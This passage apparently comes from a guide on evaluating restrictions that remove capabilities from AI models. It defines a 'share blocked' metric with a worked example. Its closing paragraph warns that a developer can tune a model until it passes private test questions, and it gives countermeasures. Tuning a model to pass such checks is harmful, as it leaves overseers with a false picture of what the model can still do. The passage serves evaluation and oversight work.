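$$\text{share blocked} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{restricted}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}$$

where each A is a model's accuracy on the same set of questions. Suppose the original model scores 70 per cent on the private questions, the restricted model 49 and the reference model 28. The restriction has then blocked half of what it could have blocked. If the same calculation on the proxy gives 95 per cent, the difference of 45 points is an estimate of the coverage gap. Without a reference model, the team can use the score for guessing, though a model with some general knowledge of the field will usually do better than that.

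Repeated testing weakens the protocol. The developer learns something about the private questions from each set of results, and may fit the restriction to those questions by adjusting the model until it passes. The cleared party should therefore limit the number of attempts, keep some questions for a final test, and write new questions for each major release.
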